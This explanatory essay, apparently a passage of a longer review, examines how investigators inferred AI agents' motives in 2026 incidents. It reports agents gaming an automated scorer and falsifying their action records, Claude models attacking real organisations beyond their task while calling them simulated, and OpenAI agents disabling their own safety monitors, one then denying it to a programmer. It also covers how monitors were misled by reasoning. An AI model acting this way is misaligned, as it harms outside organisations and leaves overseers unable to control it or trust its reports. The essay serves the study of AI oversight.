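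Some human terms are worth keeping, because words like "deception" help policymakers quickly understand the danger and help researchers decide what to look for. Waiting for proof can also do harm. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that tobacco and fossil fuel regulation came late partly because opponents kept demanding more evidence, but argue that weak evidence can justify monitoring a model or investigating further, as long as nobody presents it as settled. That seems right, although people may find it easier to ignore a warning that lists every uncertainty.

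Smolin and Wilder offer a more direct defense. They discuss a philosophical view that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, a machine's insides don't have to resemble a brain. Their results support talking about the beliefs of the most capable models, at least on the topics of werewolves and kidney disease. But they didn't test for desires, and a model can have a consistent estimate of a patient's risk without any desire to avoid being shut down.

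Researchers could test claims about motives in a similar way. In the shutdown experiment, they could tell the model clearly that allowing the shutdown matters more than finishing the task. If the model had resisted only to finish the task, it should now stop, whereas if it had resisted to survive, it should continue unless it recognized the test.

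## Incident reports in which investigators inferred an AI system's motives

When a model causes trouble outside an experiment, investigators have to work out afterwards what it was trying to do. Three investigations in 2026 attempted this with AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Some agents had broken into other organizations' systems, and others had weakened the monitoring meant to catch their misbehavior.

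Two of the investigations relied heavily on the agents' chain of thought, the notes a model writes to itself between actions about what it has found and what to do next. These notes are incomplete, but the model writes them before anyone asks it to explain itself.

### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym when about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI first reported that the agents joined the attack to steal solutions, according to The Decoder. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

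METR is an organization that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on a message board they weren't supposed to have.

The agents' situation supports METR's conclusion. Many of their tasks were impossible to solve in the required way, and within hours the agents found a shortcut to the correct answers. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had used a shortcut. An agent in that position has little use for another copy of the answer, but would benefit from knowing how the scorer checks for cheating.

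The written reasoning is less clear. METR had an AI model list the motives expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
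| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents expressed both of the top two motives, so these counts barely help distinguish the two explanations. When the AI model assigned each agent one main motive, that motive was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that it didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

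Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting. They may have had no settled motive for an investigator to discover, just as a patient who has never thought about ventilators may have no settled preference about them.

The agents also seem to have cared about more than their own scores. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked failing so that others could learn from the attempt. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain this, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behavior arose in training.

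The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that alerted one.

Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. In the cases METR saw, they reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, cites a malicious change with a misleading description as typical of the worst attempts to deceive humans.

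METR found no sign that agents also disguised their reasoning. One agent's reasoning included the question of whether its thoughts were logged. This makes the reasoning more believable, because people tend to be more candid in a diary they expect nobody to read. However, an agent skilled at disguising its reasoning would leave little sign of having done so.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5% of the attackers. The AI analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One didn't clearly call the misleading description deceptive. METR couldn't rule out that the analysts had lied.

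The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. A large share of the agents stopped running early on July 12, probably before they could use anything they had found. Seeing how they used it would have given investigators good evidence of why they wanted it.

### Believing in a simulation, or finding it convenient

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated four incidents in which Claude models attacked real organizations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In its first account, in July, Anthropic covered three of the incidents and attributed them mostly to this error. The models had apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated, as they often stated in their reasoning.

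In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based only on "what Claude said it believed". Anthropic now judged that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software on a public site while repeatedly writing that the internet it could access was simulated. The model could have been honestly mistaken, known the internet was real and written otherwise, or interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

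Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged only 1% that way.

The gap doesn't prove bias by itself, because the fresh copies hadn't read the instructions saying that there was no internet access. A model that had read them could reasonably start out 99% sure that everything was simulated. But if each new result were independent and twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, seven results would make the real internet the more likely explanation, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions.

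Anthropic also paused copies of the model at many points in the transcript and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, up to about 88% of the answers acknowledged that they might. The share later fell to almost zero for a long stretch, even though the evidence had grown stronger. The model acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its operators wouldn't see the answer (27%, compared with 13%).

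The most useful test was to change the evidence and rerun the model. If the model attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, signs that the target was real should have stopped it. When Anthropic added such signs just before the model committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted against outside systems in about 45% of reruns, the same as before.

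Telling the model outright that the site was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software there, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated site instead. This fits recklessness better than a wish to do harm, just as a driver who speeds through fog because he assumes the road is empty may still brake for a pedestrian he can see.

The model may also have simply kept doing what it was already doing, as Anthropic suspects. When Anthropic reminded it to stay within the scope of its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier.

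Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with tools that translate that activity into words. In 19% of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tools' output gave some sign that the model registered those surroundings as real. The company treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false descriptions.

### Permission, luck and a way out

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote that it had found a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. Anthropic reran the moment of discovery with different information added:

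| Information added | Reruns in which the model engaged with the company's systems |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the model's operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% only read information. The model's behavior therefore depended on whether it thought it had permission, not on whether the company was real. Yet it brought up permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked who had authorized the attack, the model always admitted that nobody had, though the question's wording may have encouraged that answer.

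The third model, an unreleased research model, stopped its attack after recognizing a real company's name. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. An investigator with only the original transcript might have concluded that the model had a firm limit, and so judged it far more cautious than it was.

Neither this model nor the fourth seems to have been eager to attack. When Anthropic let the research model abandon the task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of losing its original target. The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, tried to quit eight times during the real incident, but the command didn't work.

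Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence and no goals beyond their assigned tasks. It was less sure how to describe what had happened inside the models. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and they couldn't trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training.

### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI had much less evidence to work from in October. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes the two main cases. On October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol turned off security alerts while repairing a testing system. On October 6, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while reusing code from a different project, then told the programmer it hadn't. Both agents were doing routine coding work (Zorz, *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves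 out of being monitored*, 2026).

OpenAI considered two explanations but said it didn't yet have a satisfying one. The agents may have been overzealous in following instructions, which would be fairly harmless, or they may have had a tendency to evade monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports the disclosure.

The first case has a plausible innocent explanation. The agent had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, so if the alerts went out through that app, it may have switched them off because it took the instructions too literally. Rerunning the task without that instruction would help test this. If the agent still switched off the alerts, the explanation would look much weaker.

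The denial in the second case is harder to explain as overzealousness. But a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, and the agent may have lost track of what it had removed. To test this, researchers could have agents remove something unrelated to safety in the same way, then ask whether they had removed it. If the agents denied it just as often, losing track would be a more likely explanation than lying.

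### Evidence that investigators of people don't have

Some of the evidence in these investigations resembles what people use to judge each other, and some doesn't:

| Evidence | Nearest counterpart in judging people |
|---|---|
| Actions | The same |
| Written reasoning | A diary, or someone thinking aloud |
| Later questioning | An interview, but with only one chance to ask each question for the first time |
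| Reruns under changed conditions | None for a single past decision |
| Internal activity translated into words | None in ordinary life |

Investigators can question a model repeatedly from the same point in a transcript, which they can't do with a suspect. Each question goes to a separate copy with no record of the other conversations, so investigators can vary the wording and measure how much it changes the answers. But each answer is an explanation of the transcript, and may be a reason made up to fit it.

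Reruns most directly address the problem of the woman who eats cake every night, where several goals could explain the same behavior. Nobody can return her to the same evening, with the same memories, and change only whether she believes the cake is fresh. Anthropic could do almost exactly this with Claude. But its reruns began partway through an attack, so they are better evidence of how a model continues the attack than of why it started.

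Full simulations avoid that problem, but models can identify them as fake. In Anthropic's simulations, newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly writing that their surroundings were fake, so the results don't show what the same models would do on the real internet.

Written reasoning gives investigators details that actions can't, such as the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer. Anthropic says it still trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But the reasoning can also mislead a judge. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims about a simulation, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

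### What case reports cannot show

In the studies of people, researchers could usually score judges against the target's own answer, but these investigators had no independent record of the true motive. METR's conclusion fits the evidence better than OpenAI's first account, but nobody can calculate how often investigators who reason as METR did are right. Reruns can provide a useful check on whether an explanation predicts what a model does next, but two explanations may make the same prediction in every case anyone thinks to test.

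The published cases are also a selected group, because someone has to notice an incident and then decide to publish it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged not having publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. The acknowledgment came the day after outside researchers published a report on the episode. If agents that hide their actions well are less likely to be caught, published cases will make concealment look rarer than it is.

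Anthropic reduced this problem within its own records by searching about 481 million transcripts, and found no other incidents as serious as the four. But its earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four, and an automated search may miss behavior it was not set up to detect.

Anthropic and OpenAI were also judging their own products. A company has reason to call its model "reckless" rather than "malicious", and would have even more reason to call it "overzealous". However, Anthropic replaced its first explanation with a less flattering one in its September report, and it has agreed to let METR investigate the same incidents.

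Outside investigators depend on the companies too. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly out of concern that companies might stop inviting outsiders in.
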